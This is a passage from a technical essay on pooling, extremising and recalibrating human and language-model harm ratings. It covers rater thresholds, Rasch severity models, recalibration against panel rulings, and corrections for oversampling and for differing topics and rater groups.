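Harm ratings differ from these forecasts first in that people rarely learn the right answer. Peng and colleagues had at least 500 resolved questions per group from which to learn two weights. A developer would have to pay a panel for that many rulings, or else borrow a factor from forecasting. In Alur and colleagues' test, a correction fitted on a different benchmark still helped, but gave only about half the improvement of one fitted on the same benchmark. Both benchmarks consisted of forecasting questions, which resemble each other far more than they resemble harm ratings.

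The best factor varied by subject even within one benchmark. The weights in the best log-odds pairs summed to between 0.91 and 1.21 in politics, but between 0.29 and 1.20 in finance. A single factor may therefore not suit a developer whose raters judge both medical advice and violent fiction.

The human forecasters and the models that searched the web could each find their own evidence, whereas harm raters usually all see the same short text. None of these tests measures how much extremising helps in that case. Hedging could carry over to harm rating more easily, since a rater can be too cautious about any text. But the evidence that extremising corrects hedging is mixed, and the test on single forecasts is a reason for caution in projects that collect only one or two ratings per item.

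Harm is also much rarer than "yes" on Metaculus, so centring on 50% instead of the base rate, which did little damage there, would badly distort harm labels. With d = 1.73, it makes the extremised odds about 1.5 times too low at Metaculus's 36% base rate and 17 times too low at a 2% base rate.

Weighted log-odds failed in finance, and they would probably fail in much the same way with harm raters who all flag too readily. Multiplying the raters' probabilities by a constant would lower them but also cap them. With weights of 0.45 and 0.23, an answer that both raters were certain was harmful would get a pooled probability of only 68%. Subtracting an offset in log-odds would lower every probability without imposing a cap.

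Most of these results use the Brier score, which is barely affected by errors at the small probabilities where most harm labels lie. If 1% of a set of answers are harmful and the pooled probability is 0.1% for each, the expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than with a pooled probability of 1%, but the expected log loss is 25% worse. A developer who trains a classifier with log loss should therefore also compare pooling methods by log loss, on adjudicated items that include enough rare harms to show the difference.

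## What yes/no harm labels lose, and whether extremising restores it

Most harm datasets record each rater's answer as "harmful" or "not harmful", without a probability. For the tea answer, a developer would know only that two out of five raters flagged it. Treating that 40% vote share as a rough probability and extremising it like a pooled forecast may or may not bring it closer to the truth, depending on how raters turn a judgment into a yes or a no.

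### A vote compares a probability with a threshold

Suppose each rater privately forms a probability and answers "harmful" if it is above a threshold. The threshold need not be 50%. A rater who thinks missing a harmful answer is four times as bad as flagging a harmless one should flag everything above 20%. An offset has the same effect as a different threshold. For example, a rater with a threshold of 50% and an offset of +1.5 flags every item whose true probability is above 18%. We can't tell from votes alone whether a rater has a low threshold or a positive offset, so the model needs only an effective threshold for each rater, which is the true probability above which that rater answers "harmful".

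Suppose also that the effective thresholds, in log-odds, follow a logistic distribution with centre c and spread s. (This is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one.) An item with true log-odds θ gets a yes from every rater whose threshold is below θ, so

vote share = sigmoid((θ − c)/s)

logit(vote share) = (θ − c)/s

The vote share therefore has its own slope, 1/s, and offset, −c/s. It equals the true probability only if s = 1 and c = 0, in which case the middle 80% of raters have thresholds between 10% and 90%. With c still 0, that range is 25% to 75% if s = 0.5, and about 1% to 99% if s = 2.

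All this assumes that the target is a panel's ruling. If the target is a population share, the vote share of a random sample already estimates it and needs no extremising.

### Three groups of raters

The table gives the vote share for three groups of raters, followed by the result of extremising it with d = 1.73.

| True probability h | Thresholds around 50%, s = 0.5 | Thresholds around 50%, s = 2 | Thresholds around 20%, s = 0.5 |
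|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3%, then 0.004% | 19%, then 7% | 4%, then 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.2%, then 0.05% | 25%, then 13% | 16%, then 6% |
| 40% | 31%, then 20% | 45%, then 41% | 88%, then 97% |
| 90% | 98.8%, then 99.95% | 75%, then 87% | 99.9%, then nearly 100% |

When raters' thresholds lie close together around 50%, only about 1% of raters flag an item with h = 0.10. That share is already too extreme as an estimate of h, and extremising lowers it to 0.05%, which would mean that one such answer in 2,000 is harmful instead of one in ten. The right correction here is anti-extremising with d = 0.5.

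When thresholds are widely scattered, a quarter of the raters flag the same item. The vote share is now too close to 50%, so extremising improves it. A factor of 2 would turn 25% into exactly 10%.

Among cautious raters, whose thresholds are around 20%, 88% label an item with h = 0.40 harmful, and extremising raises this to 97%. For this group, extremising brings the result closer to the truth only if h is between about 10% and 20%, where two errors happen to offset each other. Anti-extremising with d = 0.5 corrects the slope but leaves the odds four times too high on every item, so the item at 40% comes out at 73%.

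In general, extremising turns the vote share's log-odds into d(θ − c)/s. Setting d = s leaves θ − c, which is the true log-odds only if c is zero. Extremising therefore helps with yes/no labels only when the slope, 1/s, is too shallow, and it never removes the offset c.

A developer can't work out s from the votes alone, because a collection full of clear cases and a team with similar thresholds both produce lopsided votes. But training raters on a shared policy should bring their thresholds together and lower s, so extremising is more likely to be the wrong correction for a well-trained team.

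Making raters' thresholds more alike also loses information. If every rater had the same threshold of 50%, each item would get either all the votes or none, and nobody could tell from the votes whether an item was at 1% or 49%. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, give the example of people who are all 51% sure that a picture shows one thing and 49% sure that it shows another. They all choose the same label, and the unanimous result hides their uncertainty.

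With only a few raters, much of the remaining detail is lost too. If s = 0.5 and thresholds are around 50%, an item with h = 0.10 gets no harm votes from five raters 94% of the time, and an item with h = 0.01 almost never gets one. Both usually have a vote share of zero, and no extremising factor can separate two items with the same vote share.

### Pooling hard votes depends on the clip

A developer might instead treat each yes as a probability of 1 and each no as a 0, then pool these in log-odds. Because those log-odds are infinite, the developer first has to clip the votes to 1 − ε and ε. The result is

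pooled log-odds = (2 × vote share − 1) × ln((1 − ε)/ε)

| Votes for "harmful" | Clipped at 0.9 | Clipped at 0.99 | Clipped at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 21% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 39% | 29% | 20% |
| 2 of 3 | 68% | 82% | 91% |
| 3 of 3 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

If two of three raters vote yes, the pooled probability of harm is 82% when the developer clips the labels at 0.99 and 91% when the developer clips them at 0.999. Moving the clip from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies every pooled log-odds by 1.5, which is the same as extremising with d = 1.5. A developer who picks the clip for numerical convenience may therefore not notice that it also sets an extremising factor.

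A symmetrical clip also treats a yes and a no as equally reliable, which is unlikely when harm is rare. Suppose a panel judges that 60% of the answers a typical rater flags are harmful, as are 3% of those the rater passes. A yes then has log-odds of +0.41 and a no has log-odds of −3.48, so averaging two yeses and a no gives a 29% probability of harm. That may be too low if the two raters who flagged the answer noticed different faults, but the 82% from the symmetrical clip was not based on the raters' record.

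### Majority voting is extremising without limit

Extremising a vote share of 60% away from 50% gives 69% with d = 2, 88% with d = 5 and 98% with d = 10. As d grows, the result approaches 1 for any share above 50% and 0 for any share below it, so in the limit extremising gives the same labels as a majority vote.

The limit discards more information than any finite factor does. Halving the log-odds undoes extremising with d = 2, but nobody can recover a 3–2 split from a label of 1. Adding raters doesn't help, because with enough raters the majority label shows only whether θ is above or below c. Suppose 1,000 answers each have a 10% chance of being harmful. About 100 will be harmful, but raters with thresholds around 50% will give nearly all 1,000 a majority label of "harmless". A classifier trained on those labels learns that answers of this kind are safe, while one trained on the raters'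 probabilities could learn that one in ten is harmful.

### Evidence that thresholds differ

HateXplain is a public set of 20,148 posts, each of which three crowdworkers labelled hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three disagreed on about half of the posts. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, the only disagreement was whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. The crowdworkers also marked the words that led them to their labels. In 58% of the cases where two of them split over whether one of these posts was hateful or offensive, at least half of the words that either had marked were marked by both. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. These crowdworkers seem to have seen the same evidence and drawn the line in different places, although with three people per post, some of the splits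 could be mistakes.

The four raters in *DisaBench* ranked categories of harm almost identically but agreed much less about whether a particular chatbot response was harmful or safe. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A fifth rater then judged 143 disputed cases and called 57 (40%) harmful. One adjudicator is a weak standard, but the result illustrates a limit of extremising, which leaves a tied vote at 50% whatever the factor.

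Language models that label text can have very different thresholds from people. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared the two on 1.25 million news comments. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its human raters, usually four, called it toxic, and 7.6% of the comments met that standard. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, answering the same question as the people, flagged 22%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave "toxic" a probability above one half for 57%.

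A stricter cut-off did not remove the models' sensitivity to words such as "you", as it would have if they differed from people only by a constant offset. On a 5% sample, Yue and Vance let each of seven models flag only as many comments as people had. All seven still flagged non-toxic comments containing four or more such words at 3.3 to 5.1 times the rate for those with none. Haiku called a friendly recommendation of an article toxic when it addressed the reader as "you", but not when it said "they". A model's effective threshold can evidently depend on wording that has little to do with harm. Extremising the votes of such models would produce the same error with higher confidence.

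### Wrong labels in both directions

Existing yes/no labels can also be wrong. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) rechecked part of WildGuardMix, a large collection of prompts with harm labels. They trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data and used them to find difficult prompts, whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students then judged 1,275 of these prompts without seeing the old labels.

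The new label differed for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Extremising can't correct any of these errors, because it never moves an item across 50%. A single offset wouldn't help much either, because a shift that corrected errors in one direction would add errors in the other. The errors also depended on the kind of prompt. The label changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, compared with 7.0% of the rest.

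These figures overstate the error rate of the whole collection, because Ferrao and colleagues chose borderline cases. The students agreed with each other moderately, with a kappa of 0.55. Still, their labels seem somewhat better than the old ones. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful. When the team trained a classifier on the same prompts with the new labels, its F1 score on other data rose from 0.800 to 0.811.

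The students rated prompts on a four-point scale, with "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" in the middle, and usually disagreed by only one step. Ferrao and colleagues then reduced these ratings to safe or harmful for training. That made sense for this comparison, but it treated a prompt that a student was unsure about the same as an obvious one.

### Keeping the votes

A developer who has several votes per item can keep the vote share as a soft label. The gain seems to be mostly lower confidence in wrong answers, rather than higher accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one language model on HateXplain's majority labels and another on the vote shares. Both were right on 69.1% of test posts. But when they got a post on the hateful/offensive border wrong, the model trained on majority labels was 71% confident on average, and the one trained on vote shares was 65% confident. Accuracy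 can miss such differences because it depends only on which label a model gives the highest probability.

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of majority labels more directly in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*. Five raters had judged the severity of 9,553 bullying comments on Instagram, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. A model trained on the majority labels was overconfident. They corrected this by dividing the model's scores by a fitted number. For an overconfident model, this is the multi-label version of anti-extremising.

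| Correction to the model trained on majority labels | Squared distance from the raters' label shares |
|---|---|
| None | 0.294 |
| One fitted number | 0.182 |
| Slopes and offsets fitted to the label shares | 0.144 |
| Training on the label shares, then the same correction | 0.137 |
| Limit set by having only five raters | 0.069 |

Fitting a single number closed half of the gap between the uncorrected model and the best possible score, without using any information about how the raters had split. Fitting that number to the label shares instead brought the distance to 0.161, so slightly over half of the further gain came from using the label shares and the rest from the extra slopes and offsets. On two other datasets, one about irony and one about abuse, the extra parameters added nothing. These tests show that when majority voting has pushed the labels to 0 and 1, the resulting model's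 probabilities need to be moved back from those extremes. They don't show which model would come closest to a panel's rulings, because the target in all of them is the label share itself.

Recalibration did not recover the lost detail about individual comments. Even for the model trained on label shares, the correlation between its confidence on a comment and the raters' disagreement was only 0.12. Five votes may be too few to measure disagreement on a single comment well.

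Some developers now train on vote shares from the start. For *Bielik Guard*, a set of harm classifiers for Polish, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected seven or eight ratings for each of 6,885 texts from more than 1,500 volunteers. A text that 66% of its raters called hateful has a target of 0.66. Despite these soft labels, a first version reacted too strongly to talk of crime, and the team fixed this by adjusting the threshold for that category. The change reduced false alarms but increased misses. On real users' prompts, the share of the smaller model's alarms that were correct rose from 67% to 78%, but on a test set made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts, the share it caught fell from 70% to 56%.

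Vote shares also don't record who voted. A yes from a lenient rater is stronger evidence of harm than a yes from a strict one, but both count the same. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, avoid this by keeping track of which classifier gave which answer. They had three safety classifiers judge users' requests about images and chatbots' responses to them. One classifier had three possible answers and the others two, which makes twelve combinations. Wang and colleagues sorted these into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, according to how often items with each combination were unsafe in two existing datasets. Of the training changes they tested, replacing binary labels with these levels improved the detection of unsafe content most.

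The five levels are more reliable for ranking items than for deciding which level an item belongs to. When two items were at least two levels apart, people reversed the order in about 6% of comparisons. But when people assigned levels themselves, their most common choice matched the original label in 52.5% of cases. A developer therefore shouldn't space the levels evenly between 0 and 1 and treat the resulting values as probabilities.

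### The price of asking for probabilities

Collecting probabilities avoids most of this loss if raters can give useful ones. Collins and colleagues asked 248 people to identify small pictures and say how sure they were. They averaged the answers of about 6 people per picture and compared them with an earlier dataset in which about 51 people per picture had each chosen one label. Image classifiers trained on the two sets performed about equally well, so collecting probabilities required about 8.5 times fewer people per picture.

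Collecting full answers from 6 people took longer than collecting labels from 51. Each person took a median of 32 seconds to give a full answer and 1.8 seconds to choose a label, which makes 192 seconds per picture for the 6 people and 92 seconds for the 51. But the full answer had five parts, including a second guess and a list of impossible labels, while a harm rater has to give only one number. Collins and colleagues put the time per part at 6.4 seconds. At the $8 an hour they paid, that costs 1.4 cents, about a third of the 4.2 cents that Bisharat and colleagues paid for each judgment of a comment. Ferrao and colleagues' students spent a median of 57 seconds on a prompt, including writing a sentence about what the user wanted, so in similar work one more number would add only about a tenth to the time.

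The threshold model gives a rough idea of how much information the extra time adds. Suppose every rater uses a threshold of 50%, so that the spread s comes entirely from offsets and noise. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number, then implies that one reported probability gives as much information as 1/(3v(1 − v)) votes on an item with vote share v.

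| Vote share v | Votes that one probability is worth | The same if stating a number doubles the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 7 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 34 | 8 |

For borderline items, a rater's probability is hardly better than a yes/no label, and it is worse if raters are bad at expressing their judgments as numbers. Probabilities help most on items that almost nobody flags, which are most of the items in a typical collection. But this advantage disappears if raters don't distinguish between probabilities below some level, as people seemed not to do with small proportions of dots.

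Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, doubt that people are good enough with numbers. They showed 480 people pictures of handwritten and computer-generated digits and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. About six people judged each picture. Relabelling changed the most popular answer for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the generated ones, so some of the benefit earlier studies credited to soft labels may have come from correcting mistakes.

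To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels taken from the same new answers. On disputed pictures of handwritten digits, soft labels raised the accuracy of their most capable model by 2.9 percentage points. They also cut the distance between the model's probabilities and people's answers (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) from 1.66 to 0.67. They barely changed that distance on pictures that everyone agreed about. Whether "unsure" counted as half a yes or a full one also made little difference. Judging digits with small models is very different from rating harm, but the result suggests that even one intermediate answer can preserve much of what a forced yes or no loses.

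People may also mean different things by the same number, as Collins and colleagues point out about "50%". In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) used raters' stated confidence to make soft labels for tweets about vaccines and for articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation. This raised the F1 score from 71.0 to 73.7 on the tweets and from 68.2 to 71.1 on the articles, compared with soft labels that ignored confidence. They tried several ways of converting the confidence scales to probabilities and kept the one that worked best, which turned the lowest rating into 0.6 and the highest into 1. A probability of 1 would need clipping in a log-odds pool, as a hard vote does.

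Wu and colleagues also tried to put raters on a common scale by adjusting each person's confidence according to how often other raters agreed with them. With raters' second choices already included, the adjustment raised the score on the tweets from 74.5 to 75.2. On the articles, where raters had less overlap and ten categories to choose from, it lowered the score from 71.1 to 70.4.

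## Measuring raters' biases and correcting them

A developer can measure a rater's bias by comparing the rater's judgments with a panel's rulings, but rulings are expensive. Comparing raters who judged the same item also gives some information about their biases. Exam boards have the same problem with strict and lenient markers, and one of their standard tools is the many-facet Rasch model.

### The many-facet Rasch model

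Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied the model to social media comments. Their annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insults a group, dehumanises it or calls for violence against it. Most questions had five ordered answers, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For any two neighbouring answers, k − 1 and k, the model is

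ln(P(answer k)/P(answer k − 1)) = score of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − step k

The score is how hateful the comment is, which is what the researchers want to know. The difficulty is how hateful a comment has to be before people will say yes to a question, so it is high for a question about calls to genocide and low for one about disrespect. Severity is the rater's reluctance to choose the answer that rates the comment as more hateful, as a severe examiner is reluctant to give high marks. It is the rater's offset with the sign reversed. The last term allows the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" to be harder than the step from "neutral" to "agree".

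Suppose a comment has a score of 1.5, the question has a difficulty of 1 and the step is 0. A rater with a severity of 0 has log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance of choosing the higher of the two answers. A rater with a severity of 1 has log-odds of −0.5, or a 38% chance.

With a single yes/no question there is only one step, which merges with the difficulty into a constant. The log-odds that a rater flags an item are then the item's score minus that constant minus the rater's severity. The model therefore describes how likely a rater is to say yes, and the score is a position on a scale, not the log-odds that a panel would find the item harmful. If raters state probabilities, a developer can use a simpler version and fit each report's log-odds as a value for the item plus an offset for the rater.

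The basic model also gives every rater the same slope and a constant severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) says this may be unrealistic because some raters are more consistent than others, some are harsher on particular subjects, and severity can drift as a rater works through a batch. Kennedy and colleagues kept the basic model and removed raters whose answers fitted it badly.

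### Why raters need items in common

If one rater flags 40% of the answers she sees and another flags 10%, the first may flag more readily, or she may have received worse answers. A developer can tell which by comparing their labels on answers they both judged. The developer can also compare raters A and C if each shares answers with B. But if the raters form two groups with no answers in common, the developer can't compare the groups, because adding 1 to every severity in one group and to the score of every answer that group judged leaves all the model's predictions unchanged.

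Kennedy and colleagues designed the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to prevent this. It has 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labelled by 11,143 annotators. Each annotator received 26 comments, of which 6 (23%) came from a shared reference set that covered six levels from supportive to extremely hateful. The other 20 came in groups of four, and each group went to four annotators, which linked every annotator to as many as 15 others even without the reference set. The reference set connected all the annotators in one network and ensured that none of them saw only mild comments. The severity estimates had a reliability of 94%, so nearly all the variation in them came from real differences between annotators.

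Even a perfectly connected network determines only the differences between raters' offsets. If two raters report 33% and 2.4% for the same item, their log-odds offsets could be +1.5 and −1.5, with a true probability of 10%, or +2.5 and −0.5, with a true probability of 3.9%. More items rated by these two people won't help, because adding 1 to both offsets and subtracting 1 from every item's true log-odds leaves every report unchanged.

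Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, points out the same ambiguity in a model of several forecasting methods' scores on a set of questions, and resolves it by making each set of effects average zero. This is harmless for ranking forecasting methods, but doing the same for raters means assuming that the average rater is unbiased.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark Brazilian school essays out of 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points. Measuring each judge's severity against the judges' own average instead of human marks changed neither the order of the judges nor the size of this gap. Human marks were still needed to tell whether the judges as a group were too harsh.

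Estimating each rater's error rates from agreement alone has a similar weakness. The best-known method, the Dawid-Skene model, gives more weight to raters who tend to agree with the rest. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, tested it on 39 datasets with known answers and found its probabilities overconfident on average. The model assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it probably counts shared errors as confirmation.

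### Nine language models on a human scale

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and their shared bias is easy to see. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave nine models the questions from the hate-speech corpus. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, so that each model's severity was on the human scale.

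All nine models flagged more readily than the median human, with severities from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Averaging them cannot cancel this bias, because they are all biased in the same direction. Their mean severity is −0.56, which multiplies the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by about 1.75, compared with a rater at zero. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52), so the offset will probably change when a developer replaces an old model with a more capable one.

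High agreement among the models did not mean that they agreed with people. On the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 among the models and 0.66 among people. Yet the models agreed less with the median human answer on this question than on any of the other nine.

A single severity per model did not fully describe the differences. On the overall question, every model flagged more readily than its severity predicted, but on dehumanisation, violence and genocide the models were generally more reluctant than predicted. When a comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language, 65% of people but only 22% of the models called it dehumanising. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions more literally and apply the general label to any negative language near a mention of a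 group.

When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first, most models became more reluctant to flag. The change was significant for four of the nine models, the four least capable, and cut their odds of giving the more hateful answer by a factor of 1.31 (MiniMax M2.5) to 1.84 (GPT-OSS 120B). The larger factor is 0.61 in log-odds, slightly more than the nine models' average lean. An offset measured with one prompt may therefore be badly wrong for another.

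They also estimated a separate adjustment for each combination of the nine models and 14 groups that comments were about. Of these 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant. With nearly 6,000 comments, even small differences can be significant, so the count is a poor guide to their size. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Because these offsets change with the topic, a single correction for each model would not remove them.

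Offsets can also change without any action by the developer. In Sunkavalli's tests, all five model version changes shifted severity, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Asking the same judge repeatedly made its average mark more stable but no more accurate.

### Recalibrating the pool

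Once a developer has removed the raters' relative offsets, any lean they share remains, and only adjudicated items can reveal it. The developer first fixes the pooling method, because a correction fitted to one pool may not suit another. The next step is to draw a random sample of items and have a panel rule on them without seeing the ratings. Each item then has a pooled log-odds and an outcome, coded 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Logistic regression finds the offset α and the slope β in

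logit(outcome) = α + β × pooled log-odds

where logit(outcome) means the log-odds that the panel finds the item harmful. The regression chooses the α and β that give the lowest log loss on the sample. A calibrated pool has α = 0 and β = 1.

In the earlier example of a pool with a slope of 0.6 and a shared offset of +0.6, the right correction is α = −1.0 and β = 1.67. Multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1.67 left an item with a true probability of 40% at 64%, and then subtracting 1.0 from the log-odds brings it to 40%.

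Extremising is the special case where α = 0 and β = d. Extremising around a base rate with log-odds L₀ is another, where β = d and α = (1 − d)L₀. For the 2% base rate and d = 1.42 used earlier, α is +1.63. Both methods fix in advance how the offset α relates to the slope β, whereas the regression estimates the two separately and can also give a slope below 1.

The slope can also be below 1, which means that raters' judgments are too extreme. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous, and the fitted slope was about 0.28 with an offset of about +0.09. A stated 90% should therefore have been corrected to 67%, but extremising by a fixed factor of 1.73 would have raised it to 98%. A pool of several novices would need a smaller correction, because some of their noise would cancel. The people who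 estimated proportions of dots mostly erred in the opposite direction, which is a good reason to measure the slope for each task.

Singer and colleagues' results also show that a slope alone can remove little of the calibration error. Across their 39 datasets, vote shares were underconfident on average, which is when extremising ought to help. Fitting the best factor to each dataset reduced the average calibration error only from 12.0% to 10.6%.

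**The number of rulings needed** depends mainly on how many items turn out to be harmful. If 400 random items include 20 harmful ones, the standard error of the offset is at least 0.23, which is a factor of 1.26 in the odds. If they include only 8, it is at least 0.36. Estimating the slope as well adds uncertainty. In Sunkavalli's essay data, using human marks on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that such a correction can remove. Disagreements about particular essays remained, because applying the same correction to every essay can't change their order.

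With a small sample, the fitted line may be worse than no correction. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, give a test for comparing the two. If both options start out equally likely, the test favours the line only when it improves the total log-likelihood by more than ln n, where n is the number of items (about 6.0 for 400 items).

The developer should then check the correction on adjudicated items that were not used to fit it. Near-duplicates need to be kept together, either all in the fitting set or all in the test set. Murphy warns that leaving out one forecast at a time can make a correction look too good, because other forecasts on the same question stay in the training data. The same would happen if several answers to one user's prompt were divided between the two sets.

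The developer can check the recalibrated probabilities on these held-out items with a proper score and a reliability plot. A proper score, such as log loss or the Brier score, is best on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. For the reliability plot, the developer groups items by recalibrated probability and plots the share of each group that the panel found harmful against the group's average probability. Points above the diagonal mean that the probabilities are too low, and a curve means that a straight line in log-odds was the wrong correction. With 40 items in a group and a harmful share of 20%, the standard error is 6 percentage points, so small departures from the diagonal could be chance. The score is still necessary because the plot can look perfect even for a pool that gives every item the base rate.

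A developer with enough adjudicated items could instead correct each rater separately, but the pooled probability would still need its own correction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people on a medical labelling platform judged pictures of blood cells. About half gave probabilities. A third of the pictures had known answers, which served as feedback and as data for fitting each person's slope and offset.

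Correcting each person's answers and then averaging nine people's gave the worst-calibrated labels of the four kinds tested, but fitting a second slope and offset to those averages gave the best. When 20% of the feedback pictures were cancerous, the second correction cut the share of cancerous cells missed from about 55% to 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Image classifiers trained on the labels were also best calibrated when the labels had received both corrections.

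Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem explains much of this. It shows that an average of calibrated probabilities stays too close to the base rate. Epping and colleagues averaged probabilities, so a log-odds pool might have needed a smaller second correction. But a log-odds pool is also too cautious when raters have different evidence, so the correction to the pool should come last.

### Separate offsets for topics and groups of raters

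One α cannot correct raters who flag medical answers too readily and violent fiction too seldom. Fitting each topic separately would deal with that, but some topics will have only a handful of adjudicated items. Murphy uses a compromise for forecasting questions from nine sources:

logit(outcome) = α + β × pooled log-odds + δₛ

All the sources share α and β, and each source s has its own adjustment δₛ. The fit minimises the total log loss plus a penalty λ × Σδₛ², with λ = 1. The penalty keeps each adjustment close to zero unless that source's data clearly support a larger one. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

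For harm labels, s can be a topic. If a topic has n adjudicated items with probabilities p, the fit keeps roughly a fraction I/(I + 2λ) of the adjustment that the topic's own data suggest, where I is the sum of p(1 − p) over those items. With λ = 1 and probabilities around 10%:

| Adjudicated items in the topic | Share of the adjustment kept |
|---|---|
| 5 | 18% |
| 40 | 64% |
| 400 | 95% |

In the earlier example, raters with an offset of +1 on medical answers gave 23% to an item whose true probability was 10%. If the adjustment estimated from 40 medical rulings is −1, the fit reduces it to about −0.64, which brings the item to 14%. That is still too high, but an adjustment estimated from 40 items could easily have been wrong by more than the remaining error.

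The same formula works if s stands for a group of raters, such as one language model or one labelling company, as long as each pool comes from a single group. For mixed pools, the developer should correct each group's log-odds before averaging. Since the slope is shared, separate offsets can't correct a group whose judgments are too extreme in both directions. Such a group needs its own slope, with a similar penalty pulling it towards the shared slope.

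There is little evidence that this helps. In Murphy's preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, an ordinary slope and offset raised the Brier Index, a 0-to-100 version of the Brier score, by 0.72 points, and adding separate offsets increased the gain to 0.98. Calibration produced no statistically clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Harm raters may have larger offsets than these forecasters did, but a developer should compare the two versions on held-out items before adopting the more complicated one.

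### When the sample contains more harm than the real collection

If 2% of the answers in a collection are harmful, a random sample of 400 will contain only about eight harmful ones. Developers therefore often oversample harmful answers, for instance until they make up half the sample. The fitted probabilities are then calibrated for that sample and far too high for the real collection.

The evidence in each item is the same in both collections, so by Bayes' rule only the prior log-odds need to change:

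extra offset = logit(real base rate) − logit(base rate in the sample)

For a sample that is 50% harmful and a collection that is 2% harmful, this is −3.89 − 0, or about −3.9.

| Probability fitted on the 50% sample | Probability in the 2% collection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

No extremising factor can do this, because it would leave the 50% in the second row unchanged.

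The formula assumes that the harmful and harmless items in the sample are each typical of their kind in the collection. This fails if the developer found the harmful items with a classifier, which picks up blatant cases and misses subtle ones. Kennedy and colleagues oversampled comments that seemed likely to be hateful or supportive, but gave every comment some chance of selection. With such a sample, weighting each item by one divided by its chance of selection restores the original mix.

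Suppose a developer adjudicates one in two suspicious answers and one in 200 of the rest. The weights are 2 and 200, so one harmful answer from the rest counts as much as 100 harmful suspicious ones, and the estimate may be very noisy. A regression with these weights already reflects the 2% base rate, so subtracting 3.9 as well would count the rarity of harm twice.

Raters can also cause double counting. If they believe that half of an enriched sample is harmful, and then learn that only 2% of the live collection is, they may lower their own probabilities. If they make the full adjustment and the developer then makes it again, an item that deserves 2% will end up at 0.04%.

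Raters' biases also depend on the mix of items they get feedback on. Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells among the unlabelled pictures at 20%, but varied it among the pictures that gave feedback. When half of the feedback pictures showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. A developer who measures offsets with one mix of feedback items should therefore keep that mix for the real labelling, or measure the offsets again.

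### Severity and values

Some people object that correcting for severity erases legitimate differences in values. A rater who flags more insults than others may think that insults do more harm, and a member of the insulted group may recognise slurs that others miss. Subtracting an offset from either rater's scores treats their disagreement with other raters as an error.

Kennedy and colleagues would accept part of this. They call severity a rater's "perspective", and they don't want raters to agree. In their model, two people with very different severities should give different answers about the same comment, and a good rater applies a personal standard consistently. They add that agreement doesn't prove fairness, because raters can share a bias.

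Whether to remove raters' offsets depends on the target. When the target is a panel's ruling, an offset is a prediction error, even if the rater's values are better than the policy's. But if the developer wants to estimate the share of a population that would flag an answer, removing the offsets can give a badly wrong number. Suppose half of a population would flag an answer with a probability of 73% and the other half with a probability of 0.7%. The expected share is 37%. The log-odds of the two halves are +1 and −5, so a person of average severity has log-odds of −2 and would flag the answer with a probability of only 12%. To estimate a population share, the developer should therefore keep the raters' differences and weight the raters to match the population.

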